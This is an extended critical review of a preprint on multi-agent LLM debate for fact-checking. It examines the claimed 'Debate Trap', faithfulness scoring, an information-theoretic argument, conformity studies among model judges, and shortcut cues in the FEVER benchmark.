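Shin calls the combination of stable accuracy and falling faithfulness the "Debate Trap". The formal definition compares two rounds of the same debate, an earlier round *t*₁ and a later round *t*₂. The debate exhibits the trap if, for some positive numbers ε and δ,

accuracy(*t*₂) ≥ accuracy(*t*₁) − ε  and  faithfulness(*t*₂) < faithfulness(*t*₁) − δ

Here ε is the largest loss of accuracy the definition allows, and δ is the smallest loss of faithfulness that counts. The definition does not fix either number. Accuracy can never fall by more than 1, so the accuracy condition is always met when ε is 1. Under a literal reading of the definition, a debate falls into the trap if its faithfulness decreases at all between any two rounds, even if its accuracy also collapses.

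The main evidence for the trap also does not fit the definition. Shin presents DebateCV as the "Trap proper" because its final scores differ from those of the single prompt, but the single prompt is a separate procedure, not an earlier round of DebateCV. SocraSynth is the only debate with published scores for each round, and these cover SFS but not accuracy. The definition also uses faithfulness to mean the mutual information between the evidence and the reasoning, which Shin says SFS does not directly estimate.

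If the definition allowed comparisons between conditions, with SFS as the measure of faithfulness, the result would depend heavily on ε, the tolerated loss of accuracy. At 10 points, DebateCV would qualify and SocraSynth, which lost 10.7, would not. At 5 points, no debate would qualify, only the Socratic chain of thought, in which one model reasons without an opponent. It lost 4.7 points of accuracy and 37% of its SFS.

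That result weakens the claim that debate causes the pattern. Shin could reply that it fits the broader "Reasoning Trap", which covers any system, including a single model, that keeps reworking its own text without returning to the evidence. But then the table gives little reason to single out debate. The Socratic chain of thought and SocraSynth had nearly the same SFS (0.221 and 0.213), so an opponent may add little to the loss from prompting a model to reason at greater length.

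### The majority vote

The fall from 0.349 to 0.006 is the largest in the experiment. Shin places it in a separate tier, "reasoning elimination", below "reasoning degradation" (SocraSynth) and the trap itself (DebateCV). The vote outputs only a short verdict, so there was almost nothing to score. The 300 claims would average 0.006 if five had justifications of ordinary quality and the other 295 outputs scored zero.

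Any procedure that returns only a label would score about the same. The single prompt's SFS would also have fallen to about zero if Shin had scored only its verdict, without its justification. The copies presumably argued from the evidence before they voted, and Shin could have measured how faithful that reasoning was by scoring their messages from the last round. DebateCV's SFS of 0.200 suggests that Shin scored something longer than a tally there, despite the "conformity vote". The gap between these two debates may therefore come mostly from which text Shin scored.

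A vote without discussion would help separate the effects of voting and debating. Shin left out this baseline, known as self-consistency, because the preprint's theorem about debate does not apply to independent answers. Shin has since preregistered it as a seventeenth condition for a later version, which does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. The majority-vote debate's accuracy was 0.536, 5.2 points below the single prompt's. Without the baseline, this result is also hard to interpret, because the copies might have done better or worse if they had never read each other's answers.

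The missing justification is still a drawback for people who use the verdicts, because they cannot check the word "supported" alone against the abstract. A developer could fix this by printing the reasoning of the copies that voted for the winning verdict.

### The Claude replication

Shin chose five conditions to repeat on Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the single prompt, SocraSynth, DebateCV, the majority vote and EGSR. The preprint gives overall scores for only two of them. The majority vote had an SFS of 0.011 and EGSR had 0.331.

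Shin describes these as 3.2% and 95% of the baseline. Dividing by 0.349, GPT-4o's score for the single prompt, gives those percentages. Claude's baseline would give the same percentages only if it were between about 0.346 and 0.351, which is possible, but Shin does not report Claude's baseline. If it were 0.45, EGSR would have reached 74% of the baseline instead of 95%.

The majority-vote result adds little, since a bare verdict should score near zero whichever model writes it. EGSR produced text with similar scores on two models. Neither result shows whether debate made Claude less faithful than a single prompt did. Claude's scores for individual rounds of SocraSynth, which were about as low as GPT-4o's, are the best evidence on that question, but they are indirect. Shin gives no accuracy figures for Claude, so the replication cannot show whether accuracy stayed steady while SFS fell.

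Shin also reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two models' orderings of the conditions. With five conditions and no ties, no value between 0.9 and 1.0 is possible, so 0.94 cannot come from the five conditions listed, though six could produce it. Elsewhere, the preprint gives the same figure as the correlation between the models' scores across the rounds of SocraSynth, and one of the two may be a mistake.

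### Figures that do not match

The clearest contradiction is in the results for UDPO. Shin writes that it replicates the collapse of the majority vote, and a figure caption and a passage in the appendix put UDPO's SFS at about zero. But the results table gives 0.207, close to SocraSynth's score and slightly higher than DebateCV's. If the table is right, SFS collapsed only in the majority vote condition, and the length of that condition's output explains the collapse.

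UDPO's accuracy of 0.165 is a problem whichever SFS is correct, because random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. A score this far below chance suggests that something went wrong. For example, the scoring program may have been unable to read the format of the verdicts, or the debate may have pushed the model towards the wrong label. Shin does not discuss this score, which is also an exception to the preprint's conclusion that debate tends to preserve accuracy.

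Eleven of the 16 accuracies, including those of the single prompt, SocraSynth, the majority vote and EGSR, do not fit one verdict for each of the 300 claims. An accuracy based on 300 verdicts would end in 0, 3 or 7 when rounded to three decimal places, and these do not. Shin counts 18,430 successful trials across both benchmarks and 13,630 on FEVER, which leaves 4,800 for SciFact, the full number planned. This is evidence against missing verdicts, which could otherwise explain the mismatch, since 174 correct answers out of 296 would give 0.588. Averaging over repeated runs could also explain it, but the preprint does not mention repeated runs.

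The confidence interval for the majority vote's fall in SFS, from −0.222 to −0.193, is also inconsistent with the fall from the single prompt, which was 0.343. The interval may belong to a different comparison, because its midpoint is close to 0.207, the gap between the majority vote and SocraSynth.

These discrepancies make it risky to rely on small differences in the table, or on any single condition, until someone recalculates the scores from the raw outputs. None of them shows that the main scores are wrong, and some may be mistakes in writing up the results.

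### Comparisons that hold up

EGSR is a separate procedure that starts from the claim and the evidence. It does not repair reasoning that a debate has damaged, although Shin's statement that it "recovers" 98% of baseline SFS suggests that it does. Shin acknowledges that EGSR is not designed to maximise accuracy and recommends it where the reasoning must be defensible against evidence. By the preprint's own measures, a single prompt meets that need equally well, with an SFS of 0.349 against EGSR's 0.343, and its accuracy is 10.6 points higher.

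The comparison between EGSR and SocraSynth is more favourable to EGSR. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 0.482 and 0.481, but EGSR's SFS was 61% higher. The difference in SFS does not depend on how Shin defines the trap or scores a bare verdict. However, EGSR retrieves its own passages, so better evidence may account for part of the difference.

The finding that SocraSynth has a lower SFS than the single prompt also holds up. The gap of 0.136 is too large to attribute to the choice of claims, and SocraSynth's evidence utilisation rate was lower too. It cited 50% of the supplied passages, compared with just over 60% for both the single prompt and EGSR. Errors by the entailment model cannot explain this second result, because the rate is calculated by counting citations. The cause is uncertain, since the instruction to defend one side regardless of the evidence could lower the score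 by itself. DebateCV shows a similar fall in SFS, but less evidence supports that finding.

None of the 15 alternatives was more accurate than the single prompt, and this is the most secure result for someone choosing a fact-checking method. Where the losses were smallest, the true difference in accuracy could be close to zero, but the experiment gives no reason to expect debate with GPT-4o to improve accuracy on these claims.

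Shin's table also lists an average confidence for each condition, which the preprint barely discusses. It was 0.794 for the single prompt, 0.827 for DebateCV and 0.859 for the majority vote, so these two debates had higher confidence than the single prompt but lower accuracy. SocraSynth's average was slightly lower than the single prompt's, at 0.741. EGSR's average, 0.536, was the closest of the five to the condition's actual accuracy. The preprint does not define confidence, which may be the model's own estimate or, for the majority vote, the share of copies that agreed. EGSR's close match also does not show that its confidence was higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, since a system that reported 0.536 for every claim would have the same average.

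## Why might debate loosen the tie between evidence and reasoning?

Shin explains the low faithfulness of debates with a theorem about information. If models see the evidence only at the start and then read only each other's messages, later messages cannot contain more information about the evidence than earlier ones. The mathematics is standard, but the theorem probably explains little of the loss of faithfulness on SciFact, because most of that loss seems to occur before the debaters have read each other's arguments. A rival explanation is conformity, the tendency of models to adopt the answer most of the others gave.

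### Copies of copies

Mutual information measures how much, on average, one thing reveals about another:

I(E; O) = H(E) − H(E | O)

In a debate, E is the evidence and O is what the models write. H(E) is a reader's uncertainty about the evidence before reading O, and H(E | O) is their uncertainty after reading it. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose an abstract is equally likely to report that a drug lengthened or shortened the lives of flies. A reader who has not seen it has one bit of uncertainty about the result. A model reads the abstract and writes a summary that gives the right direction 90% of the time. The summary leaves the reader with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about it. A second model then rewrites the summary without seeing the abstract, and keeps the summary's direction 90%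 of the time. Its version is right 82% of the time, including cases where the two errors cancel out, and carries only 0.32 bits.

This is a Markov chain, written E → O⁰ → O¹, because the second text depends on the abstract only through the first. In such a chain, I(E; O¹) can never exceed I(E; O⁰), a basic theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. The second model may write better prose, but its text cannot contain more information than the first about what the abstract reported.

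Shin applies this inequality to debate by treating all the messages in a round as a single output. The preprint lists four conditions: the models share parameters, they receive the evidence once, each round depends only on the round before, and the protocol combines their outputs symmetrically. The inequality needs only the second and third conditions. Shin accepts that it also holds for debates between different models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, writing that mixing models would change the speed of the loss but not its direction.

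### Losing details that do not matter

The inequality means that mutual information cannot rise from one round to the next, but it can stay the same, as it would if every model repeated its first answer word for word. Shin therefore makes the stronger claim that mutual information strictly falls whenever the step between rounds is non-injective, meaning that two different sets of messages can lead to the same result.

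A non-injective step, which can turn different messages into the same one, doesn't always lose information about the evidence. Suppose a model's first message gives the direction of the drug's effect and the outcome of an unrelated coin toss, and its second message leaves out the coin toss. Heads and tails now lead to the same message, but the second message contains as much information about the abstract as the first. A more realistic example is a vote among three models that are equally reliable and answer independently. A two-to-one tally omits which model dissented but keeps all the information about the evidence that the separate votes contained.

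A step loses information about the evidence only if the details it discards would help a reader who already has what remains to infer the evidence. Shin's formula for the size of the loss correctly gives zero for the coin toss, but Shin wrongly states that the formula is zero only for injective steps.

Majority voting usually discards something useful. Suppose three models read the abstract independently, each gets the direction right 80% of the time, and all three then adopt the majority's answer.

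| | First answers | After adopting the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each model is right | 80% | 89.6% |
| Information in one model's answer | 0.28 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Information in all three answers together | 0.59 bits | 0.52 bits |

The three answers together lose information because every answer now looks unanimous, so a reader can no longer tell a close vote from a unanimous one. Before the change, a unanimous answer was right 98.5% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 80%. However, each model's own answer now contains nearly twice as much information about the abstract as it did before.

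The theorem concerns all the messages together, while Shin defines the Debate Trap using the average for individual models. Shin acknowledges that these two quantities generally differ. The theorem therefore cannot show that a debate falls into the trap as the preprint defines it. In the example, both the average and accuracy rise. Similarly, a judge who combines several imperfect accounts may write a justification that contains more about the evidence than any one of them.

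### Does the evidence disappear after the first round?

Many debates do not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran consensus debates in which every new prompt repeated the question after the other agents' answers. If a fact-checking system used the same template, with the claim and the abstract as the question, the models would see the abstract in every round. A model that keeps the whole conversation in its context can also still refer to the abstract. Shin says that the theorem does not cover debates whose prompts include the evidence each time, but gives the experiment's prompts only in supplementary files.

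In practice, a model can also get around the restriction by using its memory. A model whose training data included the rapamycin paper could recall the result and correct another model's mistake without seeing the abstract again. Shin's proof takes the parameters as given, so it does not count what they already reveal about the evidence as information gained through debate.

Shin extends the theorem to single models that reason step by step, and predicts that long internal reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1 and o3, makes the problem worse. But such a model normally keeps its prompt in context while it reasons, so it can refer to the abstract at any step. The prediction would apply only if the system removed the evidence and the model had to continue from its own notes.

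Shin tested the mechanism by comparing EGSR with "Internal Socratic", in which the model questions itself without returning to external evidence. Internal Socratic had an SFS of 0.308, and EGSR had 0.343. Shin concludes that the closed structure is decisive, "not debate format per se". But Internal Socratic scored only 0.041 below the single prompt, while SocraSynth scored 0.136 below it. If both were closed, something other than closure must account for most of SocraSynth's loss.

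### The limit on a vote

The preprint also shows that when a debate ends in a vote among K labels, the verdict can carry at most log₂ K bits of information about the evidence, however long the evidence is. With three labels, the limit is 1.58 bits. Shin attributes the majority-vote debate's SFS of 0.006 to this limit.

The score is near zero only because Shin counts a text with no claims as having zero faithfulness. The limit is correct, but it isn't the reason, because a verdict with 1.58 bits of information could identify the right label every time, even if the three labels were equally common.

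The limit also applies to self-consistency, a vote without discussion, although Shin places it outside the theorem. The vote depends only on the independent answers, so evidence, answers and vote still form a Markov chain. The final vote loses information in the same way whether or not the models talked beforehand.

### Faithfulness scores can rise without new information

Even a debate that met every condition could improve its SFS. In the worked example, a justification with claims scoring 0.8, 0 and 0.6 had an SFS of 0.467. If a model deleted the unsupported claim, the score would rise to 0.7 without adding any information about the abstract. The model might not need the abstract to find that claim, because it could compare several copies' answers and remove any statement that appeared in only one.

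Mutual information can also be high when SFS is zero. A model that always reported the opposite of the abstract's finding would preserve a full bit of information about the direction of the effect, because a reader who knew this could reverse every answer. But the abstract would entail none of the model's statements, so each would have an SFS of zero.

Shin concedes that SFS is "not a direct estimator" of mutual information but claims that the two are empirically aligned, because the ranking of the conditions fits the theorem's prediction. But elsewhere in the preprint, Shin describes each round's SFS as the quantity that the theorem bounds. Shin never estimated mutual information for the debates, so the claimed alignment compares SFS scores with a theoretical prediction, and other causes could produce the same ranking.

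### Most of the gap appears in the first round

SocraSynth's scores for individual rounds allow a more direct check. With GPT-4o, SFS fell from 0.156 in round 1 to about 0.132 in round 2 and 0.125 in round 4, then rose slightly to 0.131 in round 5. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 0.172 in round 1 to 0.133 in round 3. Shin describes the decline as monotonic and as confirmation of the theorem, despite GPT-4o's rise in round 5. That rise may be chance. Even if it isn't, it would not refute a theorem about mutual information, and for the same reason the earlier fall cannot confirm one.

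About 86% of the largest gap between SocraSynth and GPT-4o's single prompt was already present in round 1. The single prompt scored 0.349, and SocraSynth was 0.193 below it in round 1 and 0.224 below it at its lowest, in round 4. Shin places the first exchange of arguments between rounds 1 and 2, so neither the loss of information between rounds nor conformity can explain the low starting score.

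This comparison is rough, because SocraSynth's overall SFS of 0.213 is higher than the score for any round. If we allow for this by scaling up all the round scores so that the last one equals 0.213, Round 1 scores 0.254, and 70% of the gap between the single prompt and the overall score still appears before any exchange.

The most obvious possible cause is the instruction to argue a side, since even a reasonable objection to the rapamycin claim would probably score zero if the abstract did not entail it. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring GPT-4o's arguments when it is told to argue an assigned side without an opponent. A score close to 0.156 would show that the instruction alone can account for the first-round score.

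### Agreement after one round

Conformity is a more plausible explanation for consensus debates than for SocraSynth, whose debaters are told to disagree. Shin compares how justifications drift towards the group's view with Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which 75% of participants agreed at least once with a clearly wrong majority.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly a panel of models comes to agree. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 computer programs correctly solved programming problems. The right answers came from running each program on a full set of tests. The models first judged each program without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, anonymized and in random order, and then judged the program again.

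On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time at first and 95.2% after one round of debate. Two more rounds raised this to 99.3%. The majority's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%, because the debate corrected two wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. In a larger sample of 323 programs, judges who changed their verdict after the first round moved towards the majority they had seen in 96.3% of cases, excluding ties.

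Shu ran control conditions that suggest this apparently strong conformity has a more complicated explanation. In one, Shu asked each judge to take a second careful look without showing it anything from the others. In another, the judges saw the others' real verdicts without the reasoning. In a third, they saw random verdicts with stock explanations. The table gives the results for the 280 programs with usable answers in every condition.

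| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous panels | Share of full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, for comparison | 43.2% | None |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Nothing from other judges | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement therefore appeared without any peer pressure. The judges changed a similar share of their verdicts in every condition (10.4% to 11.8%), but the verdicts they were shown seem to have influenced the direction of the changes. In a sample of 303 programs, 89.5% of the changes made after seeing random verdicts went towards the random majority. Some of this was probably coincidence, since 82% of the random verdicts were "correct" and most of the programs were in fact correct.

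Reading the other judges' reasoning added 4.3 percentage points over seeing their verdicts alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). This increase may not be due to persuasion, because the prompts with reasoning were also longer. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

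The lost disagreement had pointed to many of the panel's errors. The majority was wrong about 24 programs at first, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, all unanimously, so the panel's answers no longer showed which verdicts were doubtful, as in the example of the three models. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This changed the outcome in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, always for the better, and in none afterwards.

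The sample favours easy programs. Shu dropped a program whenever any judge's answer was unreadable, which removed more than half of them. Of the programs dropped in the first debate round, 31.1% had initially split the panel four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Doubao-Seed-1.6, one of the judges, was involved in most of the failures. Shu writes that removing it sharply reduced the losses, but the other six judges still had only 298 usable programs. Agreement among the six rose in much the same way, from 55.4% to 95.3% after one round.

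These results are about verdicts on code, not whether written reasoning follows from evidence. But they show that comparing answers before and after debate can be misleading, because models may change their answers when asked again, even without seeing another model's. A study of faithfulness across debate rounds would need the same control, in which each model revises its reasoning alone.

### Why discussion may not improve the average answer

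In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, agents influence each other without becoming more accurate on average. Each agent's belief is like a collection of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it receives, and draws again in the next round.

Suppose an agent has seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It hears three answers from agents that are also right 70% of the time and adds a ball for each answer. On average, it adds 2.1 balls for the right answer and 0.9 for the wrong one, so 9.1 of its 13 balls are for the right answer, which is still 70%. A single discussion may move the agent in either direction, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale. The expected change is zero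 only if the agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does at the start for identical copies that all read each other.

This seems to conflict with the earlier example, where three models became more accurate by adopting the majority's answer. But in the ball model, an agent that hears two votes for one answer and one for another becomes only somewhat more likely to give the majority's answer. It still chooses at random, so it does not take advantage of a majority being more reliable than a single vote.

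Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, none of which tests fact-checking. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a simple vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did better than voting on some benchmarks, including, with Qwen, one on professional medicine. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat across rounds, which Choi and colleagues present as support for their model of debate.

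Debate seems to have made Qwen agents worse at arithmetic, which the model does not predict. Their vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 67% after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. When a wrong answer wins a vote among five agents, at most two of them can be right, so the agents' average accuracy after debate was at most about 80%, and probably well below that, compared with 81% for a single agent.

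Making the agents more conformist improved accuracy. In one variation, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these changes raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, though a vote without debate did slightly better. Following the majority can help when most agents start out right, even if it makes their remaining errors harder to notice.

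The martingale result does not rule out gains from debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites it alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate improved little on voting for Qwen2.5-3B but gave Qwen3-4B a lasting gain. Two other papers describe ways to push beliefs towards the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident agents, which helps if confident agents are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to assess the discussion for themselves before they update. In fact-checking, the evidence could provide a similar push, because a model that can reread the abstract has grounds to reject a mistaken paraphrase even when every other model has accepted it.

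## Does the result hold on 1,000 Wikipedia claims?

Shin repeated the experiment with 1,000 claims from FEVER, the benchmark built on Wikipedia. SocraSynth, the two-sided debate, again had a lower SFS than the single prompt, but relative to how much the scores varied, the difference was only about a twelfth as large as on SciFact. The number of claims cannot explain this change, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

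Shin chose SciFact for its difficult, specialised claims, where a model is least likely to substitute memory for evidence. FEVER covers better-known subjects, so it helps test whether the Debate Trap is peculiar to SciFact. Shin concludes that the trap occurs on FEVER too. However, the trap combines falling faithfulness with steady accuracy, and the preprint reports no FEVER accuracy for any condition. It also reports no FEVER score for DebateCV, the condition that Shin calls the "Trap proper". The replication therefore tests only the claim about faithfulness, and mainly for one debate.

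| | SciFact | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 4,800 of 4,800 | 13,630 of 16,000 |
| SocraSynth's SFS compared with the single prompt's | *d* = −1.12, *p* < 10⁻¹⁴ | *d* = −0.091, *p* = 0.0003 |
| SFS of the majority-vote debate | 0.006 | 0.0004 |
| Parallel EGSR's SFS compared with sequential EGSR's | *d* = −0.02, *p* = 0.43 | *d* = +0.166, *p* = 0.0001 |

The majority vote scored 0.0004, which is 0.2% of the single prompt's score. This part of the result was bound to hold, because the vote again produced only verdicts. Shin writes that UDPO "replicates the pattern" on FEVER but gives no figure.

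### A small effect with a small *p*-value

Cohen's *d* divides the average difference between two methods by the standard deviation of the differences. On SciFact, SocraSynth's SFS was 0.136 lower than the single prompt's on average, and a *d* of −1.12 implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the differences followed a bell curve, SocraSynth would score lower than the single prompt on 87% of the SciFact claims but, with a *d* of −0.091, on only 54% of the FEVER claims. These percentages are only illustrations, since Shin reports that SFS is heavily skewed.

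A *p*-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were really equal. It depends on the number of claims as well as the size of the effect. For paired data, an approximate test statistic is

*z* = *d* × √*n*

where *n* is the number of claims. A result is conventionally significant when *z* is further from zero than 1.96. With 1,000 claims, an effect of 0.091 gives a *z* of 2.9, which is clearly significant. With 300 claims, the same effect gives 1.6, which is not. If debate had done as little damage on SciFact as it did on FEVER, Shin would probably have found no significant difference there.

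A *z* of 2.9 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.004, higher than the reported 0.0003. The discrepancy may arise because Shin used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences instead of averaging them and can give a different *p*-value when scores are skewed. Both values are below 0.01, the threshold Shin set after correcting for several comparisons.

### What a larger sample can detect

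If the true effect on FEVER is 0.091, the chance of detecting it depends on the sample size, as shown below. The middle row uses 852 claims, the average number of successful trials per condition. The last column bounds the error in one condition's average with 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, which Shin applies to SFS.

| Claims | *z* | Chance of *p* < 0.05 | Chance of *p* < 0.01 | Hoeffding margin for one average |
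|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | 35% | 16% | ±0.078 |
| 852 | 2.7 | 76% | 53% | ±0.047 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 82% | 62% | ±0.043 |

Going from 300 to 1,000 claims reduces the margin of error by 45% but does not make the expected effect smaller. The approximate 95% interval for *d* is −1.26 to −0.98 on SciFact and −0.15 to −0.03 on FEVER, so sampling error within each benchmark cannot account for the gap. An experiment would need about 950 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the FEVER effect and about ten for the SciFact effect.

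Hoeffding's inequality is less useful for comparing two conditions. Shin claims that 300 claims provide "tight finite-sample guarantees" for SFS gaps of at least 0.10, but the bound in the paper applies to a single average of scores between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin to 0.157 for 300 claims and 0.086 for 1,000. The guarantee therefore does not cover SocraSynth's gap of 0.136 on SciFact.

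This does not cast doubt on the gap, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores and the actual spread was much narrower. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the ordinary margin of error for 300 claims is about 0.014, a tenth of the gap. But an effect as small as the one on FEVER can be detected only by a method that uses the observed spread.

### A confidence interval that may belong to FEVER

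Shin gives a confidence interval of −0.222 to −0.193 for the majority vote's fall on SciFact. This does not match the results table, but it would fit FEVER. The majority vote scores 0.0004 on FEVER, which is 0.2% of the single-prompt score, so the single-prompt score should be about 0.2 (between 0.14 and 0.30, allowing for rounding). The fall would then also be about 0.2, close to the interval's centre of 0.208.

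The width of the interval also suggests that the result comes from FEVER. Shin reports a *d* of −0.96 alongside the interval. Dividing 0.208 by 0.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.216, so an interval this narrow would require about 850 pairs of scores. FEVER averaged 852 successful trials per condition. With 300 pairs, the interval would have been about −0.232 to −0.183.

The gap between the majority vote and SocraSynth on SciFact also matches the centre of the interval, but the interval's width doesn't fit a comparison of only 300 pairs. FEVER figures were most likely copied into the SciFact results, though this inference assumes that Shin calculated *d* from paired differences. The public outputs could show whether this happened.

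If the inference is right, the single prompt's SFS was about 0.21 on FEVER, compared with 0.349 on SciFact, and the effect of debate can be roughly converted into points of SFS. SocraSynth would have scored about 0.01 lower than the single prompt if the differences between the two methods' scores varied as little as they did on SciFact, and about 0.03 lower if the two methods' scores were equally spread but unrelated. These are falls of 5% and 13% from the single prompt's score, compared with 39% on SciFact. The lower starting point does not explain the weaker effect, because the score could still have fallen by 39%.

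### Asking questions one at a time or all at once

The standard version of EGSR generates its questions in sequence, and a variant generates them in parallel. Shin predicted that the parallel version would have an SFS at least as high. On SciFact, the two were practically equal, at 0.337 for parallel and 0.343 for sequential. On FEVER, the parallel version scored significantly higher.

SciFact's small size probably doesn't explain why it failed to show the advantage. With 300 claims, an effect of 0.166 gives a *z* of 2.9, so SciFact had about an 82% chance of detecting it at the conventional threshold. The effect observed on SciFact was slightly negative. The difference between the two benchmarks' effects is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance.

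The advantage may depend on the kind of evidence, because the EGSR versions tested on FEVER wrote their own passages instead of retrieving them. The effect is still small by the usual standards. Shin calls the SciFact result "marginal" and, in the same section of the preprint, counts the comparison among a family of tests described as confirmed, but a *p*-value of 0.43 is far from significant.

### Separating sample size from everything else

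Moving to FEVER changed the subject matter, the style of the claims and the evidence, as well as the number of claims. GPT-4o has probably seen far more text about actors and television networks than about most findings in SciFact. On familiar subjects, a model may write justifications from memory even without a debate, which would lower the single prompt's SFS and leave less faithfulness for the debate to reduce. That is consistent with the apparent baseline of 0.21. However, the score could also be low because the evidence matches the model's wording less closely, since SFS multiplies entailment by similarity.

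Claims that the evidence cannot settle could also weaken the average effect. Many of them would score near zero under any protocol, because the passages entail little of what a model writes about these claims. But this would not weaken the effect enough to explain the FEVER result. If a third of the FEVER claims scored zero under both methods and the rest behaved exactly as on SciFact, *d* would still be about −0.77.

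Missing trials further complicate the comparison, because FEVER lost 2,370, or 15% of the total, while SciFact lost none. Shin does not report which conditions they came from or why they failed. A five-round debate has more chances to fail than a single prompt because it makes many more calls to the model. A paired comparison has to drop any claim for which either method failed. In Shu's experiment on judging code, the programs dropped for this reason were disproportionately those on which the judges had disagreed. A similar loss on FEVER could have removed the claims on which debate makes the most difference.

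Subsampling would isolate the effect of the number of claims. A researcher could take the FEVER claims for which both the single prompt and SocraSynth succeeded, draw 300 at random, calculate *d* and the *p*-value, and repeat this several thousand times. The public outputs already contain the necessary data, so the test would require no new calls to a model.

The published effect size is enough to roughly predict the result. If all 1,000 claims were usable, about 95% of the subsamples would have a *d* between −0.19 and 0, and about a third would be significant at the 5% level. Almost none would come near −1.12. The test would therefore confirm that smaller samples often fail to detect the FEVER effect, but do not produce an effect as large as the one on SciFact.

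Testing whether familiarity explains the weaker effect would take a different experiment. A researcher could first ask GPT-4o for a verdict on each claim without evidence, then compare SocraSynth with the single prompt separately on the claims GPT-4o got right and those it got wrong. If familiarity is the cause, SFS should fall less on the claims GPT-4o got right within each benchmark. The FEVER and SciFact samples should also have the same mix of labels, because the share of undecidable claims affects both accuracy and SFS.

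### Guessing the verdict from the wording

Shin didn't report accuracy on FEVER, and that figure would need careful interpretation anyway, because a model can label many of the claims correctly without seeing any evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on FEVER claims alone. It labeled 61.7% of them correctly, while always giving the same answer would have scored 33.3%. The best system in the original FEVER competition, which did read evidence, scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

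The annotators who wrote the false claims had left clues in their wording. They often negated a true sentence, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", as were 90% of those containing "yet to". Knowledge of the world seemed to matter less. Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only model with word representations learned from a large body of text, and its accuracy was 57.3%. When they trained it with random representations instead, its accuracy was 54.1%.

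Evidence can still raise accuracy. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar claim-only score for RoBERTa, a stronger model, in an appendix on FEVER and other fact-checking datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 61.5% with the claim alone to 88.9% when it also saw the evidence. Without the claims labelled "not enough info", it rose from 79.1% to 92.2%.

To find out whether models were using the evidence, Schuster and colleagues built a test in which a claim's wording could not reveal the answer. One FEVER claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence supports it. They wrote a second claim, that he is an American actor, and a second piece of evidence that he is American. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence produces four examples. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other, so a model that ignores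 the evidence can do no better than chance.

Models trained on FEVER did badly on the newly written pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The competition's best system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Two people who labelled a sample of the pairs agreed with the intended answers 94% of the time, so the pairs were reasonable. BERT scored even lower, 55.1%, in a later experiment in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

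Both papers then tried to remove the shortcuts by changing how the models were trained. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training examples in which a phrase did not appear with its usual label, which raised BERT's score by 3.3 points. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, a small model learned the shortcuts first, and a larger model's training then focused on the examples the small one got wrong. The larger model's score rose to 60.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by nearly four points.

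Shin prompted GPT-4o rather than training it on FEVER's labels, so it has had less opportunity to learn that "did not" usually means "refuted". But FEVER has been public since 2018, and some of its claims and labels may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Remembering Wikipedia is the more obvious shortcut for a current model. SciFact's labels were much harder to predict from the claims' wording, as Wadden and colleagues found with a claim-only classifier.

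Altered evidence would also be a good test of whether a model relies on memory. A model that has memorized that Tim Roth is English may still label the original claim "supported" when given evidence that he is American. If a debate relied on memory more than a single prompt did, its verdict would change less often when the evidence changed. This comparison would test Shin's explanation of the trap more directly than SFS can.

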